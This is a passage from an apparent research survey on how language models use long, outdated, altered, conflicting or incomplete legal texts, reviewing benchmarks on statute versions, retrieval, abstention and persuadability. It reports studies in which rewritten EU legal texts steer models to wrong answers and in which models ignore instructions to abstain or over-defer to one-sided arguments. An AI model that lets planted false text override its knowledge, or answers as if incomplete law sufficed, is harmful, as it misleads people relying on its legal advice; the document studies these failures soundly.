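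Following cross-references from a main rule to an exception and then to a definition looks more like the step-by-step task, though usually over far less text. Even fifty provisions seldom approach a million tokens, so the large losses at that length are weak evidence about ordinary legal retrieval. They are more relevant to pasting in an entire legal code instead of searching it.

None of these tests covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026. They also lengthen prompts with meaningful text, so unlike the experiment with masked filler, they can't separate the effect of length from that of distraction. Better models generally lose less performance as prompts grow, especially when they only have to find information, but the loss has not disappeared.

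### Padding a legal question

Lou and Shin ran a direct test using 100 English multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law school exam questions. They were interested in people without lawyers, who often bury the important facts in a long story. They tested three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, and used the original questions as a short-context comparison.

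One version of the test put 10 or 30 sentences describing beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it. Another interleaved the scenery with the question, two sentences at a time, so the model had to piece the facts and answer options back together. The paper reports that accuracy generally fell in both versions and that the models' ranking changed. Some models moved in opposite directions after the same change.

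The results are suggestive at best, because with 100 questions a drop of a few points could be chance. Lou and Shin present the experiment as a starting point for discussion. They also removed all line breaks from the padded prompts. If the original questions kept theirs, some of the drop may come from running the answer options together. Sixty sentences is also a short prompt by current standards, so distraction and lost formatting are more likely causes than length.

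Lou and Shin chose scenery because nobody could mistake it for a legally relevant fact, and they expect related material to do more harm. That seems likely, but they did not test it. Scenery also differs from the random articles in the Polish study because a model could cite any of those articles as a legal basis. The German study comes closest to a test with real law. Irrelevant provisions lowered GPT-oss-120b's scores but hardly affected Gemma 4's.

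### Finding a reference in a court opinion

*Beyond the Haystack* (Srikumar, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find simple facts in US court opinions. The opinions became public after July 1, 2024, so the five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could not have learned them in training. Each model had to say whether the court affirmed or reversed the earlier decision, whether the opinion mentioned a particular person, or whether it cited a particular source. Half the citations were fakes, made by swapping two digits in a real citation. Without the opinion, the models did no better than guessing.

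The researchers compared normal opinions with scrambled ones of the same length. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 76% on normal opinions. It fell to 65% when the researchers shuffled sentences within small stretches of text, but rose to 89% when they shuffled the entire opinion. All five models followed this pattern.

Surprisingly, scrambled text was easier for the models to search than a well-ordered opinion. Srikumar and colleagues suggest that models use the surrounding text to interpret each sentence when they can, and just look for the right words when the text is too scrambled to make sense. A coherent argument may also lead a model to infer the outcome from the reasoning instead of finding the sentence that states it. Both explanations are conjecture, because the study didn't examine the models' internal workings.

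Longer opinions made the problem worse. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the error rate rose 3.1 times as fast with length in normal opinions as in scrambled ones. Length alone can't account for this difference, because both versions of an opinion contain the same number of words. The position of the reference made no clear difference. But the study compares long opinions with short ones, which may also deal with simpler cases. It has no strict short-context comparison, in which a model would see only the relevant passage from a long opinion.

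This is still a useful warning that a model can do very well on a common test, finding an unrelated sentence hidden in a long text, and yet miss a citation in a real judgment. But all five models date from 2024, and newer ones may make far fewer such mistakes.

### Whole chapters of Greek law

Models can also do well on long legal prompts. *GreekBarBench* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) draws 310 questions from the Greek bar exams of 2015 to 2024. Candidates may consult the legal codes during the exam, so for each case the researchers gave the models the full chapters containing every article that the official solutions cite. The average context is about 62,000 tokens, although a solution cites only about three articles per question. In effect, this is an oracle prompt padded with neighboring provisions.

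GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers on their use of the facts, their citations and their legal analysis. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of 13 models with 8.40 out of 10, followed by GPT-4.1 with 8.32. Human candidates averaged 7.78, but the official examiners graded them, so the scores are only loosely comparable. When two Greek lawyers graded an earlier group of models on the 2024 exam, the best scored 7.55, below the human average. Citations were the weakest part for most models, possibly because the right article stands among many similar ones, though there may be other reasons.

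The main results show that good models can work with 62,000 tokens of law, but without a short-context comparison, we can't tell whether the same models would do better with only the three cited articles. Comparing subjects is a rough substitute, since the context averages 87,000 tokens in civil law and 29,000 in commercial law. Five of the six models with results by subject scored higher in civil law. If the longer context hurt their scores, other differences between the subjects outweighed that effect.

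### Chinese legal questions in 2023

*Align on the Fly* (2023), an older paper, did vary the amount of retrieved law. It tested models on 411 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 had written from individual Chinese legal rules. The search added rules, starting with those most similar to the question, until the text reached a set limit.

| Limit on retrieved text | ChatGLM3 6B | XuanYuan 70B |
|---|---|---|
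| None retrieved | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| 200 | 82.7% | 86.6% |
| 500 | 83.9% | 92.9% |
| 1,000 | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| 1,500 | 82.5% | 94.2% |
| 2,000 | 82.7% | 93.4% |

Accuracy rose and then fell, and the paper reports a similar pattern for its other models. It suggests that the later rules were less relevant and added noise. The rise is much more convincing than the fall. At the 2,000 limit, XuanYuan answered only three fewer of the 411 questions correctly than at its best, and ChatGLM3 six fewer. Both still did better than with no law. Raising the limit added both length and competing rules, so the experiment can't show which caused the small decline. Even the highest limit is short by current standards, and a 2026 model might not show the same turning point.

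### Reciting the evidence first

If long prompts do harm, one remedy is to have the model shorten them. Du and colleagues first ask the model to copy out everything relevant from the long prompt. They then give it a fresh prompt containing only the copied text and the question.

On school math problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, the method raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Accuracy also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler to remove, so not all of the gain came from shortening the prompt. Copying out the problem seems to help a little in itself.

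The benefit for GPT-4o was smaller. On the harder of two sets of questions about a collection of documents, its score rose by 4 points at 32,000 tokens (from 68.4% to 72.4%), 2.2 points at 128,000 and 2.0 points at 4,000. If the method worked mainly by shortening the prompt, we would expect the largest gain at 128,000 tokens, not 32,000. Models that reason before answering may already do something similar when they restate the relevant facts, which would also fit their resistance to position effects. Neither study tested this, so it is speculation.

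The method depends on the model copying the right text. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and left the small open models out of the document test because copying errors lowered those models' scores. They didn't test the method on law, where it can be hard to recognize relevant text before working through the case. In the deposit dispute, a model might copy sections 10 and 11 but leave out the definition of rent. It would then answer from a short, clean prompt with no way to tell that heating doesn't count as rent. A safer version for legal work might have the model also copy definitions and cross-referenced provisions, and keep the full text available for checking.

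## Outdated and misleading law: what models do with mixed evidence

Copying out the relevant law before answering doesn't help much if two relevant passages conflict. The model still has to choose between them, and how it should choose depends on why they conflict. The deposit dispute, with a few invented additions, illustrates four kinds of conflict.

| Conflict | Example | What could settle it |
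|---|---|---|
| Two authorities disagree | Two appeal courts differ on whether a garage fee counts as rent. | Rules for ranking authorities, if they give an answer |
| Old and new versions of a rule | The former section 10 allows 60 days and the current one allows 30. | The date of the decisive event |
| Text against parametric knowledge | The prompt gives 30 days, but the model learned 60 in training. | Finding out which is current |
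| Altered text | Someone has changed "30 days" to "90 days" in a copy of section 10. | The official text |

*ConflictRAG* (2026) points out that a conventional retrieval system joins all the documents together and may not flag disagreements between them, leaving the model to resolve any conflicts.

### How a lawyer would choose

A lawyer chooses between the two versions of section 10 by looking at when the decisive event happened. The tenancy ended in March 2026, long after the current section took effect, so the landlord had 30 days. If it had ended in June 2023, he would have had 60 days.

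A tenancy that ended on 15 December 2023 is a harder case. The old rule gave the landlord until 13 February 2024, but the new rule replaced it before that date. The lawyer would look for a transitional provision, which sets out how a new law applies to events before and after the change. Without one, the old rule would usually apply, because new law does not generally apply to earlier events, a principle called non-retroactivity.

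When two authorities conflict, lawyers traditionally prefer the higher to the lower, the more specific to the more general, and the later to the earlier. Suppose a city ordinance gives landlords 45 days, which would make a payment on 15 April just in time. A lawyer would normally disregard the ordinance because a statute outranks it.

The preferences for later rulings and for higher courts can clash, though. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which describes a project to encode Italian rulings as logical rules, gives the example of neck pain. The Court of Cassation classified it as an illness in 2008, but in 2022 a lower court in Bari held that it was merely pain and not a medical condition.

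Sometimes the ranking rules give no answer, such as when two appeal courts of equal rank disagree on whether a garage fee counts as rent. When the tenant also owes $80 for a garage, the landlord must return $520 if the fee counts as rent and $600 if it doesn't, so a careful lawyer would report both figures.

### Old and new law in Chinese courts

China's Civil Code took effect in 2021 and replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, inheritance and other subjects. Courts still apply the old statutes to many earlier events. A 2023 judgment may, for instance, concern a guarantee given in 2016. For *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts had applied the old law in half of them and the Code in the rest.

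The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning or any statutory text, and had to name the provisions that applied. The score is the number of provisions that the model and the court both cited in the same version, divided by the number that either cited. A model that finds the right rule but cites the wrong version gets no credit for it.

The table gives scores out of 100, with each model in a reasoning mode. The "weak hint" is a short reminder about timing.

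| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases, weak hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3 | 13.5 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 | 1.4 | 11.3 |
| LegalOne-8B | 80.0 | 9.3 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-80B | 79.8 | 2.8 | 38.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.7 | 8.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.5 | 2.0 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6 | 9.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.0 | 14.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 23.7 | 41.6 |

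Every model did far worse on old-law cases. Applying the Code where an earlier statute governed accounted for 69% to 94% of the errors, depending on the model, and the reverse mistake for at most 14%.

The models had no added context, so it can't have caused these failures. The problem is how the models choose between versions of the law. They seem to have learned a good deal about both versions. They scored 88% to 100% on 50 questions that quoted a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or an earlier statute. They also scored above 80% on 16 questions about which law applies under a stated condition. But the prompt for those 16 questions told the models to recall the rules on the temporal effect of law, whereas the case prompt only asked which provisions applied.

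Models may know less about statute versions outside a landmark reform like the Civil Code. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave models the name of a Chinese statute and a date and asked which version was in force. The best score was about 61%. Producing the name of a version is harder than choosing between two, and many errors were only in the version label, which GPT-5.4 often left out. The low score therefore doesn't contradict the quiz results, but it is a reason not to assume models always know a statute's history.

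More reasoning did not reliably help with the court cases. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 1.4 and 2.6 on old law at every effort setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed between 13.1 and 14.6. GPT-5.4's score rose from 2.1 without reasoning to 23.7 at high effort, but Qwen3-30B scored 29.2 in its ordinary version and 2.0 in its reasoning version.

The weak hint was an instruction to pay attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law, and retroactivity. It raised the scores in the table by 10 to 36 points without specifying which version to prefer. A strong hint added a summary of non-retroactivity and its exceptions, such as applying new law where the old law had a gap. This raised Qwen3-80B's score from 38.6 to 51.2 but left Qwen3-235B's at about 32. Most of the benefit evidently came from just prompting models to consider timing.

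The hints also made models' next words less predictable where their reasoning dealt with versions of the law. Huang and colleagues suggest that the hints reopened a choice the models had treated as settled, though they acknowledge that this measure can't establish it.

The researchers tested the hints only on old-law cases, where any push toward old law would raise the score. The same push might lower scores on new-law cases, which probably make up most of the questions a legal assistant receives.

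Results for newer models suggest this trade-off is real. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.4 on old law and 78.8 on new law without reasoning. At medium effort, it scored 41.0 and 68.2, so the loss on new law offset more than a third of the gain on old law. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 32.3 on old law and 71.7 on new law at its highest setting. The gap between the two scores has narrowed a lot since Opus 4.6 but hasn't closed.

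### Retrieving the version in force

A system can give the model only the version of a law that applied on the relevant date, so that the model doesn't have to choose between versions. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested this on German statutes. In one question, a tenant emails her landlord in February 2025 to object to the termination of her lease. The landlord replies that she needed to sign a letter. This was true until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since then.

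The system takes the date from the question, discards every version that was not in force then, and retrieves provisions from the rest, either by embedding search or by having a model pick from the statute's table of contents. The table shows the percentage of questions with a fully correct outcome.

| Model and type of question | No retrieval | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
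| Claude Sonnet 3.7, recent amendment | 24.4 | 63.5 | 83.5–87.0 |
| GPT-5.1, recent amendment | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older version governs | 35.4 | 63.7 | 78.8–81.4 |
| GPT-5.2, older version governs | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, older version governs | 37.2 | 39.8 | 44.3–50.4 |

The scores without retrieval somewhat understate the models' ability, because the prompt required them to answer only from the texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions about older versions, but it still got fewer than half of the other 88 right.

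Prior and colleagues report that removing the date filter caused a substantial drop in accuracy, but they give no figure. Web search did noticeably better on questions about events after October 2014 than on questions about earlier events, presumably because search engines favor current law. The other methods showed no clear difference, so the researchers call their evidence of a bias toward recent law mixed.

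A date filter works only after someone has made a legal judgment about which date matters. That date is usually clear in the German questions. In the Chinese guarantee case, it could be the date of the guarantee, the default or the court's judgment. If two parties signed a contract before the Civil Code took effect but their dispute is about performance afterwards, the Code applies.

The filter also depends on a complete record of amendments. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had models check whether answers cited internet technical standards that were still in force. For 24 outdated standards, the researchers deleted the replacement from the amendment record, which then listed the old standard as current. Given the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations. When the prompt also included the faulty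 line from the record, it caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none.

The added context did harm here because a single line outweighed evidence the models could otherwise interpret. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but also brought back false alarms. Legal databases can have the same gaps when they lag behind new amendments.

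Labeling old texts may be safer than relying on the model to detect their age. Shah and colleagues cite a study in which outdated documents led models to replace correct answers with wrong ones. Explicitly stating when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models.

### Altered EU law

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri et al., 2026) tested what models do when the legal text they are given is false. Its 1,127 multiple-choice questions covered pairs of linked EU acts, such as a regulation and a later one that repeals part of it. Models answered with no text, with the true texts, and with versions that another model had rewritten to make a wrong answer look right. The rewrites changed details such as dates, scope and the relationship between rules, but never stated the wrong answer. The prompt included instructions to use the texts when relevant and reliable, and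 to watch for misleading details.

The last column gives the smallest share of each model's correct closed-book answers that must have turned wrong, judging by the overall scores.

| Model | No text | True texts | Altered texts | Correct answers lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 32% |
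| Mistral 3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 80% |

With altered texts, all the models except Llama scored below the 25% expected from guessing. This means the texts led those models to particular wrong answers rather than merely confusing them.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on authoritative-looking text and that larger models do so more. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the altered texts replaced the true ones, so a model could often check them only against its own memory. A lawyer given a convincing forgery of an obscure regulation might also be fooled. The models that made the best use of the true texts also tended to lose the most accuracy with the altered ones, as we would expect if they were simply reading carefully.

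The evidence on model size is weak. The study tested only two families at more than one size. The larger Qwen model resisted slightly better than the smaller one, and the two GPT-OSS models resisted about equally well.

The researchers also argue that law is more vulnerable than medicine, where they ran a parallel test. This clearly holds for the GPT-OSS models, which still answered more than half of the medical questions correctly when given altered texts. But four of the other five models scored even lower on medicine than on law.

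In a further experiment that comes closer to mixed evidence, the researchers altered between 20% and 100% of the text and tested GPT-OSS 20B. With 20% altered, the model scored 35.7%, compared with 88.4% with true texts and 53.9% with no texts. A mostly accurate context can evidently be worse than none if the false part bears on the answer. Real retrieval errors are rarely designed to mislead, so they should usually do less damage.

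### Competing legal arguments

When courts disagree, there may be no correct answer to score models against. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, instead measured how easily the quality of advocacy sways a model. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judge, each reading the facts and one argument from each side.

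The researchers assigned sides at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if the choice of advocate made no difference. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and 90% of cases, depending on the judge. Some sensitivity to the advocate is desirable, because a judge should respond to a better argument, but the effect of order is harder to defend. Swapping which side came first changed the outcome in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.1 at medium effort, and 58% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning.

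The number of arguments had a small effect that varied by model. Four Qwen set-ups and one GPT-5-nano set-up favored the side that made more arguments, while both Gemini 3 Pro set-ups and one GPT-5.1 set-up favored the side that made fewer. The other twelve showed no clear preference for either.

Seeing an argument for only one side had a much larger effect on some models. The researchers first asked each model to decide a case without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite side. Qwen3-32B with reasoning reversed its decision 93% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5.1 at medium effort and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with its larger reasoning budget. These tests didn't involve retrieval, but a search that returns only one line of authority would put a model in a similar position.

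### Whether to remove conflicting law

The argument for a small context is that every added provision might contradict the right one. If each had an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one contradiction among k provisions would be 1 − 0.98^k, or 18% for ten provisions and 64% for fifty.

Real contradictions are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Outdated versions tend to rank near the top, as the former section 10 did in the deposit example. A small k therefore gives little protection against outdated law, and filtering by date would do more.

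Some systems try to remove conflicts altogether. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a general-purpose system that checks each new passage against its collection and can withhold one that contradicts the existing ones. In law, such a system could withhold the current rule and keep the outdated one. For example, when a legislature shortens a deadline from 60 days to 30, the new section contradicts the old one already in the collection.

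The broader objection is that disagreement is often part of the law. Judges must hear both sides partly for fairness, but Suttle and Lillis note that the principle also reflected a belief that judges who do so are more likely to decide correctly. De Martim argues that when a court decision may have changed what a rule means, a retrieval system should rely on an authoritative source for the change or flag the question as one of interpretation, rather than silently infer the change.

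*Falkor-IRAC* (2026) applies a similar policy to Indian case law. When two benches of equal size have reached opposite conclusions, the system still gives an answer, but it lists both cases, marks the conflict as unresolved and reports low confidence.

Filtering by date is compatible with this policy as long as the relevant date is clear, because the other version does not legally apply. If some of the facts predate an amendment and others follow it, the model needs both versions, with their dates, and any transitional provision. Two conflicting decisions from courts of equal rank should both stay in the context. In the garage example, a system that dropped one of them would give the tenant a single figure, either $520 or $600, without showing that another court had ruled differently.

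## Incomplete law: the risk of selecting too little

The main objection to small contexts is that a system can make the answer plainly wrong by dropping an exception or a definition, not just hide a disagreement by dropping one of two conflicting rulings. In the deposit case, $1,000 is a reasonable answer for a model that receives only section 10, because that section reads like a complete rule and gives no indication that section 11 lets the landlord keep $400.

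A context is sufficient if it contains all the law needed to settle the question. This is harder to achieve when the outcome depends on several provisions. If a search had an 80% chance of finding each core provision, independently of the others, it would find all three provisions in the deposit case only 51% of the time (0.8³). This is only a rough guide, because real searches don't miss provisions independently and a definition is probably harder to find than a main rule.

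Zubaer and colleagues found that ten provisions from the answer key preserved most of the oracle's benefit on the German exams. These exams may understate the risk of selecting too little, because a long opinion covers many issues, so one that misses an exception loses a few points. The same omission would make the answer to the tenant's one question wrong.

### Noticing that a provision is missing

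In March 2026, Jung and colleagues tested whether models notice such gaps. One part of CALRK-Bench has 279 multiple-choice questions based on 22 inquiries to the Korea Legal Aid Corporation, each answerable from statutes alone. Each question gives the inquiry and some law, then asks which further provision matters most. One of the four options is always that no further law is needed.

In one inquiry, a retired employee of a bankrupt company asks whether unpaid retirement pay must go through the bankruptcy procedure. The model receives an article under which "estate claims" are payable at any time, outside that procedure. The article does not specify whether retirement pay is an estate claim, so the model should choose the article on the scope of estate claims. A tempting wrong option is a labor-law article that gives employers 14 days to pay a departing worker.

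The questions come in three versions:

- **Sufficient** (49 questions): the model has all the provisions it needs, and the right choice is that it needs no more.
- **Partial** (107): the model has some of the needed provisions and must pick a missing one.
- **Insufficient** (123): the model has a misleading provision instead and must pick a needed one.

The misleading provisions are 370 of the 731 that courts had cited alongside a right one. They were chosen because they led GPT-5 to a different conclusion, which may make the test a little harder for GPT-5 than for other models. Guessing would score 0.25.

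| Model | Sufficient | Partial | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.885 | 0.717 | 0.753 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.973 | 0.651 | 0.756 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 1.000 | 0.636 | 0.721 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 0.993 | 0.648 | 0.737 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.633 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 0.878 | 0.654 | 0.715 |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | 0.327 | 0.757 | 0.748 |

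GPT-5 at low effort scored 0.973 with sufficient law but 0.651 with partial law. Part of this drop may reflect a tendency to treat the law as complete. The same option is correct in every sufficient question, so a model that favors it will score well on those questions and badly on the others. The ordinary Qwen model showed the opposite tendency: it identified missing law relatively often, but it also answered that more law was needed in two-thirds of the cases where the law was sufficient.

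Jung and colleagues report that more reasoning tended to lower scores with partial law. This fits a finding that Lou and Shin cite from AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions. Training for reasoning worsened abstention on that test by 24% on average. But when GPT-5's reasoning effort rose from minimal to low, its score fell 6.6 points with partial law and rose 8.8 points with sufficient law. With partial law, the reasoning version of Qwen scored 10.3 points lower than the ordinary version, but with sufficient law it scored 55.1 points higher. Reasoning seems to make these models more likely to conclude that they have enough law, which is wrong only when the law is partial.

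Almost every model did worse when given only part of the relevant law than when given a misleading provision. Having some of the relevant law may make a gap harder to notice than having none of it. The evidence is thin because all the questions come from 22 inquiries. The scores also don't measure whether a model's legal answers are correct. A model could notice a gap and pick the wrong provision to fill it, or miss the gap and still give the right advice from memory.

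### Adding text that could not help

Jung and colleagues suspected that incomplete law leads a model to recall related material from its training and fill the gap with it, without detecting that it has done so. Since even irrelevant text can displace what a model learned in training, they put unrelated material before the questions, expecting the model to rely less on its memory. One version added sentences from Chinese legal questions not directly related to the Korean question. Another added random strings to check whether any effect came from length alone.

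With the Chinese legal text, GPT-5's accuracy on partial sets rose by up to 4.4% at low reasoning effort but didn't change meaningfully at minimal effort. Random strings made almost no difference, so a longer prompt alone can't explain the gain. Coherent text seems to have had some effect that random strings didn't.

This result is consistent with the suspicion but supports it only weakly, because the largest gain was at most five of 107 questions. The added text might also have made GPT-5 more likely to request further law in general, which would raise its score on partial sets without improving its judgment. The result also does not justify padding prompts, because the unrelated text did not supply the missing provision.

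### One provision out of two

The Korean fire-safety benchmark that Chae and colleagues published in April 2026 tests answers more directly. Each of its 3,395 multiple-choice questions depends on two linked provisions. For example, one provision compares the openings in a wall with 1/30 of the floor area, and another defines floor area by the centerlines of the walls. The answer to a question about which definition to use is only in the second provision. The fifth option is always that the model can't answer from the information given, and a model that chooses it is counted as abstaining.

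The table gives percentages. With only one provision, abstaining is the sole correct response.

| Model | No law: correct / wrong / abstained | Both provisions: correct / wrong / abstained | One provision: abstained / answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58.4 / 25.6 / 16.0 | 81.7 / 10.2 / 8.1 | 52.3 / 47.7 |
| HyperClovaX 14B | 65.1 / 30.5 / 4.4 | 84.5 / 10.2 / 5.3 | 43.0 / 57.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.3 / 36.9 / 6.8 | 79.5 / 14.9 / 5.7 | 51.3 / 48.7 |
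| Qwen3 32B | 60.5 / 26.5 / 13.0 | 86.1 / 9.5 / 4.5 | 54.4 / 45.6 |
| GPT-4o | 66.6 / 18.5 / 14.9 | 85.2 / 1.3 / 13.4 | 72.1 / 27.9 |

Giving the models both provisions raised accuracy by 19 to 26 points compared with giving them no law, so they could use complete law well. With one provision missing, they still answered between 28% and 57% of the questions, although the prompt told them to answer only from the text and to abstain if it did not contain the answer.

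The benchmark counts any answer as wrong when a provision is missing, even if the full law would give the same answer. The last column is therefore not a rate of false legal answers. The models got 56% to 67% right with no law at all, so many of these unsupported answers may have been correct. The experiment shows that models often don't abstain when told to, but it doesn't establish that one provision makes their answers worse than none.

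A model can also abstain too often. Even with both provisions, GPT-4o abstained on 13.4% of questions, while Qwen3 32B abstained on 4.5% and answered slightly more questions correctly. But Qwen gave wrong answers about seven times as often as GPT-4o, so a fire inspector might reasonably prefer GPT-4o's mix of results. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, which may have given it some advantage.

Further training on legal text made the trade-off worse for the two Qwen models. They answered more questions correctly when given no law or both provisions, but abstained less often when one provision was missing. Chae and colleagues warn that such answers may be more persuasive because they sound like competent legal writing.

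An incomplete search can still be much better than none. The benchmark also includes 876 real inquiries to Korea's National Fire Agency and uses the agency's replies as the answer key. GPT-4o answered 24.5% of them adequately when given no law, 44.0% when given five retrieved provisions, and 59.0% when given the provisions that the agency's replies relied on. Retrieval therefore produced 57% of the gain that came from providing the agency's own provisions, although even the best search method in the study found only about 58% of the needed provisions in its top ten results. All five models in this test did better with retrieval than without it.

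### When the wrong passages look right

Models that lack the law they need are more likely to decline to answer when the passages they receive are obviously irrelevant. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on the 100 criminal-law questions from Legal RAG Bench. In some conditions, the models received ten passages, none of them from the part of the Charge Book that contained the needed passage. The models correctly declined 95% of the time when the ten passages were random, but only 74% to 77% of the time when a keyword search or one of two good embedding searches had picked them.

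The same kinds of passages also made models decline too often when the needed passage was there. With that passage alone, the models attempted an answer 81% of the time. With nine distractors from those searches added, they attempted one 73% to 75% of the time, and the share of fully correct and supported answers fell from 67% to between 58% and 62%. Plausible distractors thus made it harder for the models to tell whether a set was complete. This matters when choosing k, because a larger k adds such distractors whether or not it also retrieves the missing passage.

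A second model can help decide when to decline. Demir tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, on his set of court holdings after removing the correct holding from some items. Jev, the most cautious, still picked a holding in 30% of the items with no correct one and wrongly abstained in 26% of the items that had one. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a holding more often when none was correct (38%) but wrongly abstained much less often (4%).

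Demir then accepted Gemini's answer only if another decision model agreed with it. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items. In exchange, the share sent to a person for review even though the right holding was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation costs r times as much as an unnecessary review, the check pays for itself when

9.0 × r > 9.7

or when r is above about 1.1. A wrong citation in a court filing surely costs more than that. But the check may work less well for missing exceptions. A holding from the wrong case doesn't fit the passage that cites it, and a second model may spot the mismatch. Section 10 fits the deposit dispute perfectly well, so two models could easily agree on $1,000.

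### Statutes without the case law

*Reasoning Over Recall* (2026), a single-author preprint, makes the boldest claim about incomplete law. It reports that models' accuracy fell from 87% with no retrieved text to 78% when the search returned a statute but left out the court decision that controls how the statute applies.

The 239 questions come from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, and cover hearsay, trademark distinctiveness, and whether a court has jurisdiction over a defendant. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question in three judicial roles, with and without the retrieved law. That makes 239 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 4,302 trials, but they reuse the same 239 questions, so they are not independent.

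On hearsay, accuracy fell by 21 points. Rule 803 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows certain out-of-court statements as evidence, but the Supreme Court held in *Crawford v. Washington* that the Constitution can still keep such a statement out of a criminal trial. The preprint's explanation is that the models recalled *Crawford* when given no text, but followed Rule 803 when given its text. That would be the same kind of displacement that the Polish exam results suggest.

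The comparison can't establish that the missing decision caused the loss of accuracy. *Technical Setup of "Reasoning Over Recall"* compares the incomplete law only with no law. No model received both the statute and the controlling decision, *Crawford*. If accuracy had risen to 90% with both, the missing decision would be a likely cause of the loss. If it had stayed at 78%, the statute's text would be lowering accuracy whether or not *Crawford* came with it.

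The loss also seems to come almost entirely from hearsay questions. If every trial counts equally, the 21-point drop on those 94 questions accounts for about nine-tenths of the loss, and accuracy on the 145 questions in other subjects fell by only about a point. The system withheld a controlling authority in those subjects too.

The explanation for hearsay is doubtful. The hearsay task in LegalBench is to decide whether evidence is hearsay, which depends on the definition in the Federal Rules of Evidence. *Crawford* concerns whether a court may admit certain statements, so recall of the case shouldn't change a model's answer. Rule 803 lists exceptions under which hearsay is admissible, which might lead a model to label admissible hearsay as "not hearsay". If so, Rule 803 was a near-miss provision, and the model needed the definition instead.

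The judicial role assigned in the prompt also affected accuracy. Accuracy fell by up to 12.1 points when the prompt told models to interpret strictly by ordinary meaning and ignore consequences, and by as little as 3.8 points when it told them to focus on fairness and real-world effects. The models may therefore have adhered to the statute partly because the prompt told them to.

*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) does include a complete comparison, though for contracts instead of statutes. A model answered numerical questions using either a whole credit-card agreement or retrieved excerpts, and did worse with the excerpts. Manual inspection suggested that the loss came mainly from conditions, exceptions and links between sections that the excerpts left out. This is better evidence that omissions cause errors, but the reported effect is small.

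### Following cross-references

A system can complete a selection by following the references in the provisions that the search returns. This works best if developers preserve those references when they split up the law. *LabourCrew* (2026) describes a system for labor law that stores each proviso (a clause that qualifies a rule) separately but always links it to its rule. When a provision refers to several sections, the system creates a link to each.

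Chae and colleagues use links to reorder search results. The top 15 provisions pass some of their relevance on to the provisions they cite, whose scores become

similarity + 0.3 × bonus × (1 − similarity)

The bonus is smaller if the citing provision cites many others, or if many provisions cite the same target. A provision with a similarity of 0.40 and a bonus of 0.80 gains 0.3 × 0.80 × 0.60, or 0.144, which raises its score to 0.544. One with a similarity of 0.90 gains only 0.024 from the same bonus. The method therefore mainly helps provisions that share little wording with the question.

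On the real fire-safety inquiries, this raised recall at k = 10 from 48.7% to 53.3% with one embedding model, but only from 53.8% to 54.7% with a better one. The number of provisions in the prompt stays the same, so every provision that moves into the top ten pushes another out.

Jalocha and Michelsen's thesis *CRAwLeR* (June 2026) tested a harder kind of search on Polish and Danish statutes, in which the passage with the answer makes sense only together with another passage it refers to. One question asks when public art schools receive their textbook subsidy. The right passage gives the dates for "the grant referred to in paragraph 1" without mentioning schools or textbooks.

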